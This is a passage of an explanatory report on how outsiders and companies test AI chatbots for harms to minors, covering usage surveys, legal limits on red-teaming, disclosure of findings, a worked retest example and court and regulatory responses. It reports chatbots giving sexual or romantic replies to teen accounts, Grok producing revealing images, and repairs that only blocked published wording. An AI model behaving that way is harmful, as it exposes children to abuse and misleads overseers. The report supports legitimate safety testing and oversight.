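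On 8 January, X limited the account's image creation to some paying users, and about a week later it announced a ban on pictures of real people in revealing clothes. Conger and colleagues found that Grok then mostly ignored requests for bikinis but still produced leotards and one-piece swimsuits. On 15 January, Common Sense Media's testers could still easily get revealing pictures from a free account. The public count fell sharply after the first restriction, but it would not have included anything users made privately in Grok's app or on its website, where the restrictions didn't apply.

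### How common are these conversations in real use?

For private conversations, the companies have the best data. In October 2025, OpenAI published estimates for ChatGPT by user and by message:

| Possible sign in the conversation | Share of weekly users | Share of messages |
|---|---:|---:|
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |
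| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |

The share of users is three to seven times the share of messages, a difference that Meta's single percentage doesn't show. The real gap for suicide is probably wider, because OpenAI counted implicit signs in messages but only explicit ones for users. Among a million weekly users, 0.15% is 1,500 people.

These figures describe the users' state of mind, not how often ChatGPT responded badly, and OpenAI gives no separate figures for minors. Its test results don't show how often ordinary users get bad responses either. GPT-5 met OpenAI's standard in 91% of more than 1,000 difficult conversations about self-harm and suicide, but the company had picked conversations that were likely to go wrong, as it later did for Astra.

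Surveys cover minors better, but their figures for companionship and romance vary widely. Business Standard's *How do teens use AI companions?* cites a Pew survey in which 12% of American teenagers used AI for emotional support or advice, and puts romantic use at 4% to 6%. Common Sense Media's head of tech policy said that more than 70% of teenagers used chatbots for companionship, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Chatbots Have Moved Quickly from Novelty to Daily Emotional Support* (2026). HealthDay's *AI Chatbots Lure U.S. Teens With Fun, Romance and Hidden Dangers* (2026) describes a survey of nearly 3,500 teenagers in which 35% of chatbot users had wanted romantic companionship.

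The estimates probably differ largely because the surveys asked different questions. Someone who once flirted with a chatbot as a joke might say yes if asked whether they had ever done so, but wouldn't list romance as a reason for using AI. Even the lowest estimate, 4%, would be 40,000 in every million teenagers, so a test account that starts a romantic chat behaves like a real minority of teenagers.

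Young people bring other sensitive subjects to chatbots too. Vilcarino (2026), in *Most Kids Use AI Chatbots, Some Seeking Advice on Sensitive Topics*, reports on a survey of more than 1,000 children aged 9 to 17 by Thorn, a child-safety organisation. It found that 29% had sought guidance on a sensitive or intimate topic and 31% had talked about romantic feelings or relationships. Many users are younger than the 13-year-olds testers usually imitate. Nearly half of children aged 9 to 12 have used a chatbot or companion, according to Chatterjee (2026), in *Nearly 2 out of 3 teens and tweens use AI chatbots*.

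Records of real conversations would be better evidence than surveys, but researchers get them only from people willing to share them. *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025) examined chat sessions donated by users of companion chatbots. Emotional support appeared in 80.3% of the sessions, romantic or intimate role-play in 68.0%, and role-play about illicit or taboo scenarios in 30.7%. People who donate chats may differ from those who don't, although embarrassment presumably makes the most explicit chats less likely to be donated.

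*Me and My Bot* (2026), a study of Reddit posts about AI companions, found that sexual role-play was the main subject of fewer than 8% of the posts about relationships with chatbots. This can be consistent with the donated chats because the researchers gave each post a single subject, so a post about companionship that also mentioned sex counted only as companionship. Some of the forums also ban explicit material, and people may not want to discuss it with strangers. The researchers limit their claim to what users write posts about.

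The most alarming figures about children come from Aura, a company that sells monitoring software to parents. According to The Week's *The dark side of how kids are using AI*, Aura gathered data from 3,000 children aged 5 to 17 and found that 42% used AI for companionship or role-play. By age 13, the most common subject was sexual or romantic role-play. Aura benefits when parents worry, its findings hadn't been peer reviewed, and children whose parents buy monitoring software may not be typical.

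So whether a real user would do what a tester did depends heavily on the product. On a general assistant such as ChatGPT, conversations about suicide or emotional dependence are a very small share of the total, though they involve many people. On companion apps, romantic role-play seems to be an ordinary use, and a company that offers characters for it can't reasonably call a romantic test manufactured.

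None of these sources measures how often minors receive harmful replies. The closest is the survey in HealthDay, in which 13% of teenagers who had used chatbots reported exposure to suicidal messages and 15% said a chatbot had encouraged risky behaviour or self-harm. These figures rely on teenagers' own accounts, without transcripts. The survey's headline figure of 47% for any potentially harmful interaction also includes milder problems, such as uncomfortable personal questions.

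Meta could supply much of the missing data by publishing how many under-18 accounts received at least one sexual reply in a month, how many such replies each account received, and how often its chatbots refused when a teenager asked for one. OpenAI's per-user estimates show that a company can calculate such figures. An outside auditor could check a sample of the replies without publishing any child's conversation.

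## What may a tester lawfully do, and what should be published?

An auditor invited by Meta to check its chatbot's replies would have the company's permission. Reporters and campaign groups usually test without permission, which limits what they can try and how much of it they can safely publish.

### Terms of service and lost accounts

People who open a chatbot account accept the company's terms of service, which commonly forbid users to get around the safeguards and require accurate account details. An adult who runs a scripted persona test on an account registered as a 13-year-old's necessarily breaks the second rule. If every outsider obeyed that rule, only the companies could test their teen accounts, unless someone took the worse option of asking real 13-year-olds to do it.

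Breaking the terms of service isn't usually a crime, and the most likely penalty is losing the account. Replacing a new account takes a few minutes, but losing one with weeks of realistic history can end the study. Bans can also distort the results, because a company that closes accounts when it notices probing stops only the testers who are making progress.

In the United States, testers may also worry about the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking. The Justice Department adopted a policy in 2022 of not charging "good-faith security research" under that law, according to Mithani (2025), in *How Congress Could Stifle The Onslaught of AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material*. But a company could still sue, and a prosecutor might not accept that a flirtatious reply to a child's account is a security flaw.

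Company staff don't have these problems when they test their own product. Their employer can waive its terms, create accounts of any age and switch off the filters. Contracted testers can get the same permission, but only from the company that hired them. The contractors who tested rival chatbots for Meta had its approval, but that didn't exempt them from the rivals' terms.

### Safe harbours and flaw reports

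*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre et al., 2024) proposes that developers make two voluntary commitments to people who test in good faith and in the public interest. Under a legal safe harbour, a company would not take legal action against testers who followed the established practices for disclosing security flaws. Under a technical safe harbour, it would not close their accounts. Testers need both because, even if a company promises not to sue, they cannot keep testing without access.

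In 2024, Meta and Anthropic reserved the right to decide, at their "sole discretion", whether a tester had acted in good faith. Longpre and colleagues regard changing this as the most important condition of a legal safe harbour. They are right, because a company that dislikes a finding has an obvious motive to decide that the tester acted in bad faith.

Companies can also reasonably object that a researcher and a person who wants the forbidden content may send identical messages, and that the latter can claim to be a researcher. Testers could register in advance, but then the company would know which accounts to treat carefully, and a reporter could no longer be sure of seeing what an ordinary customer sees. An independent body could hold the register and reveal a name only if the company moved to close that person's account. Even then, a company cannot promise immunity from criminal law,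 and it can withdraw a voluntary commitment at any time.

Longpre and a larger group went further in 2025 with *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, which borrows more from software security. It proposes standard reports for AI flaws, disclosure programmes that cover more than security bugs and include a legal safe harbour, and a shared system for sending each report to everyone the flaw may affect. The shared system suits chatbots well because several products may run on one model. A standard report could also include fields for details that informal testers often leave out, such as how many times they tried.

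Chatbot failures fit this system less well than software bugs do. A programmer can usually reproduce a bug by following the same steps, but a chatbot may fail only once in 50 tries, and its maker may not agree that the reply was a failure. Developers could also receive thousands of screenshots with no easy way to rank them. Sharing a working method with more companies also makes it more likely to leak.

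Developers have adopted parts of these proposals. Anthropic and OpenAI, for example, have run bounty programmes that pay vetted outsiders for certain jailbreaks, chiefly ones that could help someone make biological or chemical weapons. These programmes give testers clear permission, but only on subjects the company has chosen, so they don't cover a reporter testing whether a companion chatbot will flirt with a 13-year-old.

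### Why some tests are crimes

Criminal law is the main obstacle to testing whether a model will produce sexual images of children. A red team that gets a model to produce such an image may have committed an offence by making it, whatever the reason for the test. The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that finds child sexual abuse material (CSAM) online and works to have it removed, warned in a 2025 statement that testers could commit an offence if they "inadvertently created criminal imagery".

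Developers therefore mostly use indirect tests. Mithani describes one suggested by the child-safety organisation Thorn, which is to check whether a model can make an image of a child and, separately, an image of a nude adult. If it can do both, it can probably combine them. A developer could respond by removing one of those subjects from the training data, but that may not be enough. Elissa Redmiles, a computer scientist at Georgetown University, told Mithani that her team had filtered a model's training data to remove about 94% of the examples of a concept, such as images of children. In preliminary results, the model could still produce an image of a child wearing glasses.

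An indirect test can show that a model has the capabilities needed to produce the image, but not how often a determined user would get it, whether the product's filters would catch it, or whether a fix has worked. So developers can't directly measure attack success rates for this kind of image, although they report them for other harms.

Specialists can sometimes find failures after they happen. In *AI chatbots and child sexual abuse* (Hardy, 2025), the IWF says its analysts acted on 17 reports of AI-generated CSAM from a single website between 1 June and 7 August 2025. The site offered chatbot characters for simulated sexual scenarios with children, and the images' metadata confirmed that explicit prompts had produced them. This is firm evidence of a failure in real use, but it was found only after the images had been made.

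Most of the tests that reporters and campaign groups have published were written conversations. Laws on images don't cover these, but other laws can. When the UK government listed the offences for which authorised testers might need a defence, it included publishing an obscene article, sending indecent messages over a public network, and possessing advice on abusing children. A chatbot's answer could fall under any of the three, depending on what it contained and what the tester did with it. A newsroom that plans to test sexual role-play on children's accounts therefore needs legal advice before it starts.

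### US law

American law is complicated because the First Amendment protects some fictional material. In 2002, the Supreme Court struck down a ban on virtual child pornography made without real children. A later law, section 1466A, covers computer-generated images only if they are legally obscene. Traverse Legal's *Is AI-Generated CSAM Illegal?* explains that an image can still be illegal even if no real child exists. Riana Pfefferkorn, a policy fellow at Stanford University, wrote in *New Paper on AI-Generated CSAM* (2024) that the Constitution protects some of this material but not, for example, faked pornographic images of teenage girls.

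Testers can't rely on that distinction, because they don't know in advance what the model will produce. Mithani found no federal protection for companies or researchers who test models for CSAM. Arkansas and some other states exempt adversarial testing from their own laws, but a tester there could still face federal charges. Thorn's engineers told her they would do more red-teaming if they knew which parts were lawful. To check one of their own models, they have to wait for partners authorized to store and review the material.

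Pfefferkorn wants Congress to pass a narrow safe harbour. The Justice Department could act faster by publishing a letter promising not to prosecute people for such tests, and a president could issue an executive order, but a later administration could cancel either. The department could also make private agreements with individual companies, but these would not protect anyone else.

One fear is that abusers would pose as safety testers. Pfefferkorn suggests limiting the protection to a company's employees and contractors, which would make impostors easier to exclude. But it would also exclude every independent tester, so a campaign group that wanted to check a company's claims about how its product handles this material would have to rely on information from the company itself.

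After Grok's image scandal in January 2026, Pfefferkorn argued in the New York Times that Congress should hold hearings and write the safe harbour, according to Newser. *Adequate Red Teaming of A.I. Models Requires Better Policy*, on the blog Pixel Envy, agrees with her about the law but doubts that xAI has much interest in making its model safer. The facts of the case support that doubt, because most of the known victims were adults, and xAI needed no new law to use photographs of consenting adults to test whether Grok would undress them.

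Congress has made more progress on a related bill, the *Safe Cloud Storage Act* (2025), which passed one chamber in May 2026, according to BillTrack50. The bill would protect approved cloud companies that store CSAM for the police, but it doesn't cover testing.

### The UK's testing defence

British law is clearer on synthetic images. In 1994, Parliament extended the Protection of Children Act 1978 to "pseudo-photographs", images that appear to be photographs, however they were made. A 2009 law covers some less realistic images, such as cartoons. A lawyer quoted in Mondaq's *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* points out that AI images now fall anywhere between these two kinds, so it may be unclear which offence applies. A tester could still face prosecution under one law or the other.

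On 12 November 2025, the government proposed changes to the Crime and Policing Bill that would let some testers do this work lawfully. Its *Delegated powers memorandum* (2025) explains that developers could not identify when their safeguards failed or verify that a fix worked. The bill already contained a power to authorise tests for abuse images. The Home Office minister Lord Hanson wrote in a letter (2025) that the new version also covers extreme pornography, intimate images of people who have not consented, and advice on grooming. Including grooming advice matters for chatbots because it extends the plan from pictures to text.

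The bill has since become law. Under the commencement rules in section 255 of the Act, the testing provisions took effect two months after it passed, on 29 June 2026. But section 111 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* doesn't itself allow anyone to test anything. It allows a minister to make regulations that provide the defence, and several steps have to follow:

1. The government drafts the regulations, after consulting the Scottish and Northern Irish authorities where they touch on devolved law.
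2. Parliament approves the draft.
3. A minister authorises particular testers and sets conditions for their work.

The regulations can require testers to pay fees and can set fines for breaking the conditions. The UK AI Security Institute, which is helping the Home Office to design the conditions, writes in *Our approach to tackling AI-generated child sexual abuse material* that they should prevent leaks, limit what testers do and protect their wellbeing. The government doesn't appear to have made the regulations yet. Testers can't rely on the new defence until it does, so it is premature to say that Britain has legalised such tests.

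Even a finished scheme will probably exclude most informal testers. The institute expects ministers to authorise "a small number of organisations", and the government's announcement, *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source*, names AI developers and charities such as the IWF as candidates. A short list would limit how many people produce and handle this material, but its weakness is that developers can decline to take part. Rani Govender of the children's charity NSPCC welcomed the change but said testing should be mandatory, according to Digital Watch's *UK moves to curb AI-generated child abuse imagery with pre-release testing*. Her objection is sound, because the companies that care least about the problem are the least likely to apply.

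British testers also have to take care with images of adults. Mondaq's *Online Safety Reforms To Be Fast-tracked Amid Rising AI Risks* explains that it has been a crime since 6 February 2026 to create an intimate image of an adult without consent, or to ask for one. A reporter in London who repeated The Verge's test of Grok with a celebrity's name would therefore take a legal risk, which they could avoid by using a photograph of a consenting colleague. From 6 November 2026, it is also an offence to possess or publish certain kinds of pornography, including scenes in which an adult pretends to be under 16. PCB Byrne's *The Crime And Policing Act 2026* (2026) notes that these offences cover AI images that a reasonable person would take to show real people. Someone with a "legitimate reason" for having the image has a defence, but has to prove it.

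Account bans may also become a legal duty. The communications regulator Ofcom plans to require online services to ban users who generate CSAM and to keep them from returning. The rules are expected to take effect in early 2027 if Parliament approves them, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *Ofcom raises the bar on tackling child sexual abuse material*. A service under that duty could hardly promise to keep a tester's account open, so any exception for authorised testers would have to come from the regulator or the government.

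### What to tell the company, and when

Testers who stay within the law still have to decide what to publish. Most of the better-known testers contact the company before publishing, as The Wall Street Journal did with Meta and Common Sense Media did with OpenAI.

Security researchers often give a company a fixed period, commonly 90 days, to fix a flaw before they publish it. This makes sense for a chatbot if the company can fix the failure in that time and publishing early would help people exploit it. It makes less sense if the company chose the behaviour, as Meta did with romantic role-play, because parents would go three months without information they could use.

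Contacting the company early also lets it change the product before anyone else can check the finding. Testers can protect themselves by repeating the test and saving dated recordings before sending the first email. They should also ask the company what it changed, because blocking one sentence and retraining the model can look the same from outside for a day or two.

### Should the working prompts be public?

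If testers publish their exact prompts, other people can repeat the test, check whether the failure persists after an announced fix, and judge whether the wording was fair. The Center for Countering Digital Hate did this with its ChatGPT prompts. Without the prompts, it is hard to answer a company that calls a test "manufactured".

Publishing a working prompt lets anyone copy it. The developer may also block that wording without fixing the underlying weakness. The published prompts would then stop producing harmful output even though the chatbot was still vulnerable. A tester who keeps some prompts private can use them to check whether the weakness itself was fixed.

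Whether to publish a prompt depends on how much its wording would help someone misuse the model. When The Verge reported that Grok had a "spicy" preset, it revealed nothing that users couldn't already see on their screens. A prompt that reliably gets a model to explain how to make a weapon may supply what an attacker lacks. It therefore seems reasonable to publish prompts that an ordinary teenager might type and to withhold those that took skill to find. Common Sense Media withheld its Grok images and the Journal withheld explicit text, but readers lost little because a plain description was enough to establish the failure.

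Testers can show material they withhold from the public to qualified reviewers, such as clinicians or child-safety researchers, who check whether the transcripts support the published article. The article should name these reviewers, and the company that makes the chatbot shouldn't choose them. Readers would still have to trust the reviewers, but they wouldn't have to rely on the tester alone.

CSAM is an exception to all of this. In Britain it is a crime to distribute or show such an image, as well as to make one, so a tester can't simply pass it to a reviewer, an editor or the company. A tester who produces one by accident should stop, avoid copying or forwarding it, and get legal advice at once on how to report it. The published account can record that the test ended there and why.

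Failed attempts are the easiest part to publish, because a list of approaches that a chatbot refused helps an attacker very little. A newspaper with no room for the list can give the totals and explain how it counted them in one sentence.

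## What should a safety assessment do with a finding from informal probing?

A published transcript eventually reaches someone who has to act on it, such as the company's safety team, an outside evaluator or a regulator. They have to decide whether to restrict the product immediately and how much testing to do before calling the problem fixed.

### From a transcript to a tested repair

The procedure below assumes that the assessor works for the developer or has its help. Outsiders can follow most of it, but they usually can't bring back an old version of the product or change its safeguards.

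1. Save the full transcript with the date, app version, model name, registered age, plan, mode and memory settings. Companies change chatbots without notice, and a team that doesn't know which version failed can't tell whether a later refusal means that somebody fixed the problem.
2. Try to reproduce the failure on new accounts and on accounts with weeks of use. This shows whether the reviewer's result was a rare accident and whether it depends on the account's history. Testers should follow the reviewer's plan without pasting in the same messages, because the chatbot's replies will differ and the old messages will soon make no sense.
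3. Check whether the company's rules allowed the output. If they did, engineers have no fault to repair, and the finding belongs with whoever sets the rules.
4. Rate the severity before estimating the likelihood. People who already believe that a failure is rare will be tempted to call it minor. Severity depends on what the reply contained, who received it and whether anyone can undo the harm.
5. Write variants with different characters, opening subjects, moods and wording. The reviewer found one route to the failure, and other users will take other routes.
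6. Run the variants, count every session and report the failure rate with an interval. The rate shows how urgent the repair is and gives the retest a figure to beat.
7. Repair the cause. If the team only blocks the reviewer's wording, the next user will get through with different wording.
8. Retest with variants that the engineers haven't seen, in new conversations. OpenAI warns that changes to its parental controls may not take effect immediately and that some apply only to new conversations, according to TechRepublic's *ChatGPT for Teens Adds New Safeguards* (2026). A tester who continues an old chat may therefore be testing the old settings.
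9. Send harmless requests on the same subjects. The easiest way to pass a retest is to refuse everything that mentions love or the body.

### A worked example

In an invented example, a reviewer reports that a companion chatbot rated for ages 13 and over became sexual after 40 minutes. The reviewer used an account registered to a 14-year-old, did not change the settings and made a few mildly romantic remarks. The first sexual reply was the companion's 74th. The company's rules allow teenagers innocent romantic stories but no sexual content.

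| Test | Result | Decision it would justify |
|---|---|---|
| The company compares the transcript with its logs | The transcript is genuine | Switch off romantic role-play for teenagers while testing continues |
| 20 repeats of the reviewer's approach | 3 became sexual (15%; 95% interval 5% to 36%) | Keep it off and run a full test |
| 200 scripted sessions | 14 became sexual (7%; 4% to 11%) | Repair the product before switching it back on |
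| The same 200 scripts after the repair | None became sexual | Go on to new scripts |
| 200 new scripts after the repair | 5 became sexual (2.5%; 1% to 6%) | Keep it off and repair again |
| 300 harmless requests, before and after the repair | Refusals rose from 6 to 27 | Narrow the new filter |
| 300 more new scripts after the second repair | None became sexual (upper limit 1%) | Run a much larger test before switching it back on |

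After the first row, the team tests an internal copy in which romantic role-play is still on.

The 20 repeats confirm that the reviewer's experience wasn't a one-off, but the interval is too wide to be useful for much else. Even if all 20 had produced no harmful output, the company couldn't have dismissed the report, because the true rate could have been as high as 14%.

The developer can also load the reviewer's conversation up to the message before the failure and generate the next reply 100 times. If 60 of those replies are sexual, the conversation had already gone wrong by then, and the developer needs to intervene earlier. If only one is, a better filter on individual replies might be enough.

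Each of the 200 sessions uses its own script, so the interval needs no adjustment for repeated scripts. A script sets out a persona, an opening subject and rules for how to react, because nobody can write 80 messages in advance for a conversation that changes with each reply. At an hour each, the sessions take five people a full week, though a simulated user could run them faster.

The user flirts in 50 of the scripts and wants company, a story or help with a bad day in the other 150. Eleven of the 14 failures come from the flirting scripts and three from the rest. Those three deserve disproportionate attention because the users hadn't asked for anything romantic. The earliest failure comes after 22 minutes, so a test of ten-minute chats would have missed all 14.

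Half the sessions use accounts with weeks of history, and these produce ten failures, compared with four on new accounts. The companion's memory may be the cause, but chance could also explain a gap of that size, so the team should run more sessions on both kinds of account before redesigning the memory.

A clean result on all 200 scripts would have put the upper limit at 1.5%. The company could then have treated the problem as less urgent, but the transcript would still be genuine, and the reviewer's approach would belong in the company's tests of every new version.

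After the first repair, the old scripts produce no failures and the new ones produce five. The engineers used the old scripts while making the repair, so the clean result mostly shows that the repair works on those scripts. To check that the new scripts are a fair test, the team also runs them on the unrepaired version, and 15 sessions fail. The new scripts are therefore about as hard as the old ones, and the repair probably removed about two-thirds of the failures.

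After the repair, the companion also refuses 9% of the 300 harmless requests, up from 2%. The 300 include questions about consent, puberty and how to turn down a date, and a teenager who can't get an answer to one of these may go to a worse source.

The final test found no sexual sessions, but it only puts an upper limit of about 1% on their rate. If teenagers held 50,000 long romantic sessions a week and behaved much like the scripted users, a rate just under 1% would mean that nearly 500 of them turned sexual. To lower the limit to 0.1%, the team needs about 3,000 sessions without a failure, which in practice means using simulated users. The company might reasonably decide that romantic stories for 13-year-olds aren't worth that effort and leave the feature off.

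### When one transcript is enough

In this example, the company restricts the product before measuring a failure rate. That is justified because the possible harm is severe, the logs confirm the transcript, and teenagers lose very little from a temporary restriction. To shut down a service that people in distress relied on, the company would need more evidence that doing so would do more good than harm.

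One transcript can also be enough when the company's rules permit the behaviour. But one transcript of something mild, such as a flattering remark, is a poor reason to retrain a model.

Some people would object to reacting quickly even to severe cases, because reporters publish the most shocking failures, which may not be the most common. A safety team that spends a month on a scandal may neglect a duller failure that affects far more people. In Common Sense Media's 2026 results, ChatGPT for Teens refused explicit sexual role-play but often left out crisis resources. This fits the objection, but it doesn't show that work on the first problem took time from the second.

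The other half of the objection is that quick repairs tend to cover only the published example. Grok still produced pictures of people in leotards after X banned revealing pictures, and Meta's first repair missed users who said only in the chat that they were underage.

These are good arguments against calling a quick repair finished, but they are much weaker against a quick restriction, which may take an afternoon and doesn't disrupt the team's other work. Waiting is also risky, because more people will try a method once a newspaper describes it. The team should restrict the product at once when a verified failure could seriously harm a child, and keep the case open until the product passes tests on unseen variants. It should then use planned tests and usage data to decide where most of its time goes.

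### Did the repairs last?

There is little evidence on whether fixes made after press reports lasted, because most testers who checked did so within weeks. The Atlantic's retest of Gemini, for example, can't show whether the chatbot still refused the same approaches a year later.

Meta has the longest public record. It changed its chatbots after The Wall Street Journal shared its findings in early 2025. Later that year, Reuters reported on internal documents showing that the chatbots could "engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual" (Hay, Knauth and Novak Jones, 2026, *Meta ordered to pay $567 million in New Mexico*). By September, according to The Hill, Meta had removed that language and announced new limits on teenagers' conversations about self-harm, suicide, disordered eating and potentially inappropriate romance.

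Meta therefore had to act on romantic conversations with minors at least twice in one year, which suggests that its first repair was too narrow. But the documents may predate that repair, so they don't prove that the chatbots returned to their old behaviour. The September announcement isn't evidence that the second repair worked.

ChatGPT's parental controls are another partial case. In November 2025, the Family Online Safety Institute tested an earlier version with a simulated teenager's account and found weak age checks, delays before settings took effect, risky content and purchases inside the chat. TechRepublic rightly warns that these results don't establish anything definite about ChatGPT for Teens, which OpenAI launched nine months later. But in 2026 Common Sense Media found another delay, the three-hour wait for parental alerts. A similar weakness seems to have survived the redesign,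 even if the exact fault was different.

Testers could learn much more by repeating their published tests after three months and again after a year. Anyone could do this with the Center for Countering Digital Hate's ChatGPT prompts. Companies could help by stating when they last tested for each publicised failure and on which version.

### How the Journal's tests reached officials

On 27 May 2025, a month after the Journal's article, the offices of 28 states' attorneys general wrote to Meta's chief legal officer. The letter (Office of the South Carolina Attorney General, 2025) relied almost entirely on the newspaper. Of its 26 footnotes, 22 cite the Journal's article about the tests, two cite another Journal article, and the other two cite an earlier letter to Congress and a bill. Even the quotations from Meta's guide for parents came from the Journal.

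The officials mentioned no testing of their own. They also left out the refusals the Journal had described and the changes Meta had already made. This was acceptable in a letter asking for information, but it would have been a weak basis for a penalty.

They asked six questions and wanted answers by 10 June. The first was whether Meta had removed guardrails to allow sexual or romantic role-play. Any assessor should settle early whether a finding results from policy or a failed safeguard. The other five questions were about whether such role-play was still available, including to minors or with characters that posed as minors, and whether Meta meant to stop it, but not about how often it happened.

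In September 2025, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer-protection agency, ordered seven companies, including Meta, OpenAI and Character.AI's maker, to provide information about companion chatbots. Among other things, it wanted to know how common sexually themed conversations between chatbots and minors were, and how the companies tested for harm. In *Statement of Commissioner Melissa Holyoak*, Holyoak (2025) says she had urged the agency to open such a study because of reports of alarming conversations with young users, citing the Journal and the Washington Post.

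*Statement of Commissioner Mark R. Meador* (Meador, 2025) starts from different evidence, the case of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide in April 2025 and left long logs of his conversations with ChatGPT. The logs came from real use, not a staged test, but what they show about the chatbot's part in his death was still an allegation.

The FTC used its power to conduct studies that have no specific law enforcement purpose. It therefore didn't need to prove that any company had broken the law, and a few verified transcripts were enough reason to begin. The study could also supply the counts that the reporters lacked.

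### What the New Mexico ruling rested on

According to Bloomberg Government's *Meta Says Child Safety Isn’t Guaranteed in New Mexico AG’s Trial*, New Mexico's case against Meta grew out of an undercover investigation in which the attorney general's office created accounts for fictional children aged 14 and under. The platforms showed these accounts sexually explicit images and posts even when the fictional children had expressed no interest in such material. Meta's internal chatbot failure rates made news during the trial, but the case was not a ruling on chatbots, and the state filed it in December 2023, more than a year before the Journal began its tests.

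The NYU Center for Cybersecurity's *Evidence from CCS Research Center Impacts Landmark Ruling* (2026) describes one decoy, a fake profile of a 13-year-old girl, as "simply inundated with images and targeted solicitations" from abusers. Decoy accounts closely resemble scripted persona tests, but these tested a social network and its adult users, not a chatbot.

In March 2026, the jury found that Meta had violated New Mexico's consumer-protection law 75,000 times, and it set the maximum penalty of $5,000 per violation, or $375 million. To count the violations, jurors had to estimate how many people under 18 in the state had used the platforms because Meta hadn't properly informed them of the risks, or would have stayed away if it had. The calculation didn't involve a chatbot failure rate.

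The jurors heard some evidence about chatbots, including Damon McCoy's disputed testimony about Meta's red-teaming report. The headline of Axios' *Unreleased Meta product didn't protect kids from exploitation, tests found* (2026) now attributes the report's figures to a product Meta never launched. Since the jury didn't have to rule on chatbots separately, its verdict doesn't show whether it believed McCoy or Meta about them.

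Judge Bryan Biedscheid held the second part of the trial in May, without a jury, and ruled in August that Meta's platforms were a public nuisance. He ordered the company to pay $567 million into a fund and follow safety rules for five years. In the First Judicial District Court's *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026), he relied mainly on public health data, testimony from doctors, teachers and police, and Meta's own research. For example, a 2019 internal document reported that 26% of the people Instagram recommended to groomers were teenagers.

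Very little of the 68 pages is about chatbots. The judge made one finding about them, relying on Brian Levine, an expert on online child exploitation, who testified about how adults and teenagers could misuse Meta's chatbots for sexualised conversations. The judge did not cite any newspaper's tests or a failure rate. Based on that finding, he ordered Meta to prevent users under 18 in New Mexico from having romantic or sexualised interactions with its chatbots, and to prevent adults there from using them to simulate such interactions with a minor.

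His reasoning applies directly to the complaint that tests are "manufactured". He noted that Meta had argued at length that teenagers work to get around its age checks, yet expressed "exasperated surprise" that people didn't use its chatbots as instructed. He found such misuse "not only foreseeable but reasonably expected". By that standard, a company can't dismiss a test merely because the tester misused the product, at least if teenagers would plausibly misuse it the same way.

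### Who checks whether Meta complies?

Levine had asked for more outside checking than the judge ordered. According to Hughes (2026), in *Meta has ability to verify users' age, reduce CSAM*, he proposed that Meta pay for a yearly independent audit of its age checks. The auditor would test how easily users could get around the checks and would report to the court and the public. He also argued that only a court order would make Meta's existing protections last, since the company could otherwise change them whenever it wanted.

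The judge accepted much of the second point. Meta can't weaken the minimum protections in his order during the five years without the state's written agreement or the court's permission. But he adopted Meta's age-check proposals, which he called "far from ideal or sufficient", and the order doesn't include the annual audit.

He also refused the state's request for an independent monitor because it was "extremely vague" about what the monitor would measure and what would count as compliance. He wrote that a monitor at a polluting factory usually checks whether known pollutants are within satisfactory levels. The state's monitor would also have decided what to measure and what levels were satisfactory. Anyone asking a court to order outside testing of chatbots should therefore bring a written list of tests with a pass mark for each.

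Meta must report on its own compliance twice a year and file the reports with the court. Education Week's *Judge Orders Meta to Build New Child Safeguards* (2026) quotes Brooke Istook of Heat Initiative, which worked on the Character.AI study, as saying that somebody would now be "checking the homework of these companies". But Meta will still write the reports, and the judge had criticised its existing safety reports as insufficient. An expert had testified that they measured Meta's ability to detect problems rather than how common the problems were. Reports about its chatbots could easily have the same weakness.

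Outside findings could inform the review of Meta's compliance. The First Judicial District Court allows the state's justice department to assign that review to any agency or organisation it chooses, so the department could hire a group with experience of testing chatbots on teenagers' accounts. The state can ask for penalties if Meta doesn't comply. The judge can also appoint a monitor later for a specific requirement that keeps causing disputes.

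Because Meta must "prohibit and prevent" romantic conversations with minors, one verified transcript from a New Mexico teenager's account might be enough to bring the company back to court. A judge would still have to decide whether a single failure violates the order. For detecting new child sexual abuse material, Biedscheid required a baseline figure within 30 days and an improvement of at least 5% by the end of the five years. He set no such measure for chatbots and didn't define "romantic". The state would have a stronger case if it defined the term and counted its test sessions before it complained.

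The chatbot rule applies only in New Mexico, Meta has no deadline for making the changes, and the company plans to appeal, Education Week reports. The judge wrote that his orders don't apply to WhatsApp, which also offers Meta AI, so a New Mexico teenager's conversations there may fall outside the rule.

He ordered Meta to keep its research library open and to let university oversight boards, rather than Meta, decide who qualifies to use it. That should help people who study Facebook and Instagram posts, but it probably won't help anyone assess the chatbots, because the library contains public posts and not private conversations with Meta AI.

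### Audit rules in 2026

California's law on companion chatbots, SB 243, took effect in January 2026. It requires companies to publish a protocol for dealing with users who express suicidal thoughts and, from July 2027, to report every year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention. Lawmakers removed a requirement for regular third-party audits before passing the bill.

When a company knows a user is a minor, SB 243 requires it to take reasonable measures to stop its chatbot from producing sexually explicit images or directly telling the minor to engage in sexual conduct. The invented companion in the worked example might not have broken this rule, since its role-play was only text. People injured by a violation can sue, and an outsider's test could support their case, but the law doesn't create a formal channel for testers to submit findings.

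SB 53, California's law on the most advanced models, lets members of the public report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services. It also requires large developers to disclose how much they used third-party evaluators. But the law is about catastrophic risks, and it defines these incidents by events such as deaths, injuries and loss of control over a model, so a companion chatbot becoming sexual with a 14-year-old would not qualify.

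Virginia was at an earlier stage. Its legislature sent two chatbot bills, one of them about companions and minors, to its technology commission, JCOTS, for study during the 2026 session. JCOTS's *Supplementary Report* (2026) recommends that future legislation require transparency and make independent public oversight easier, and it offers several options for doing so. Until the legislature adopts one, a tester in Virginia who finds a serious failure can take it to the company, a reporter or the attorney general, but none of them has to repeat the test.
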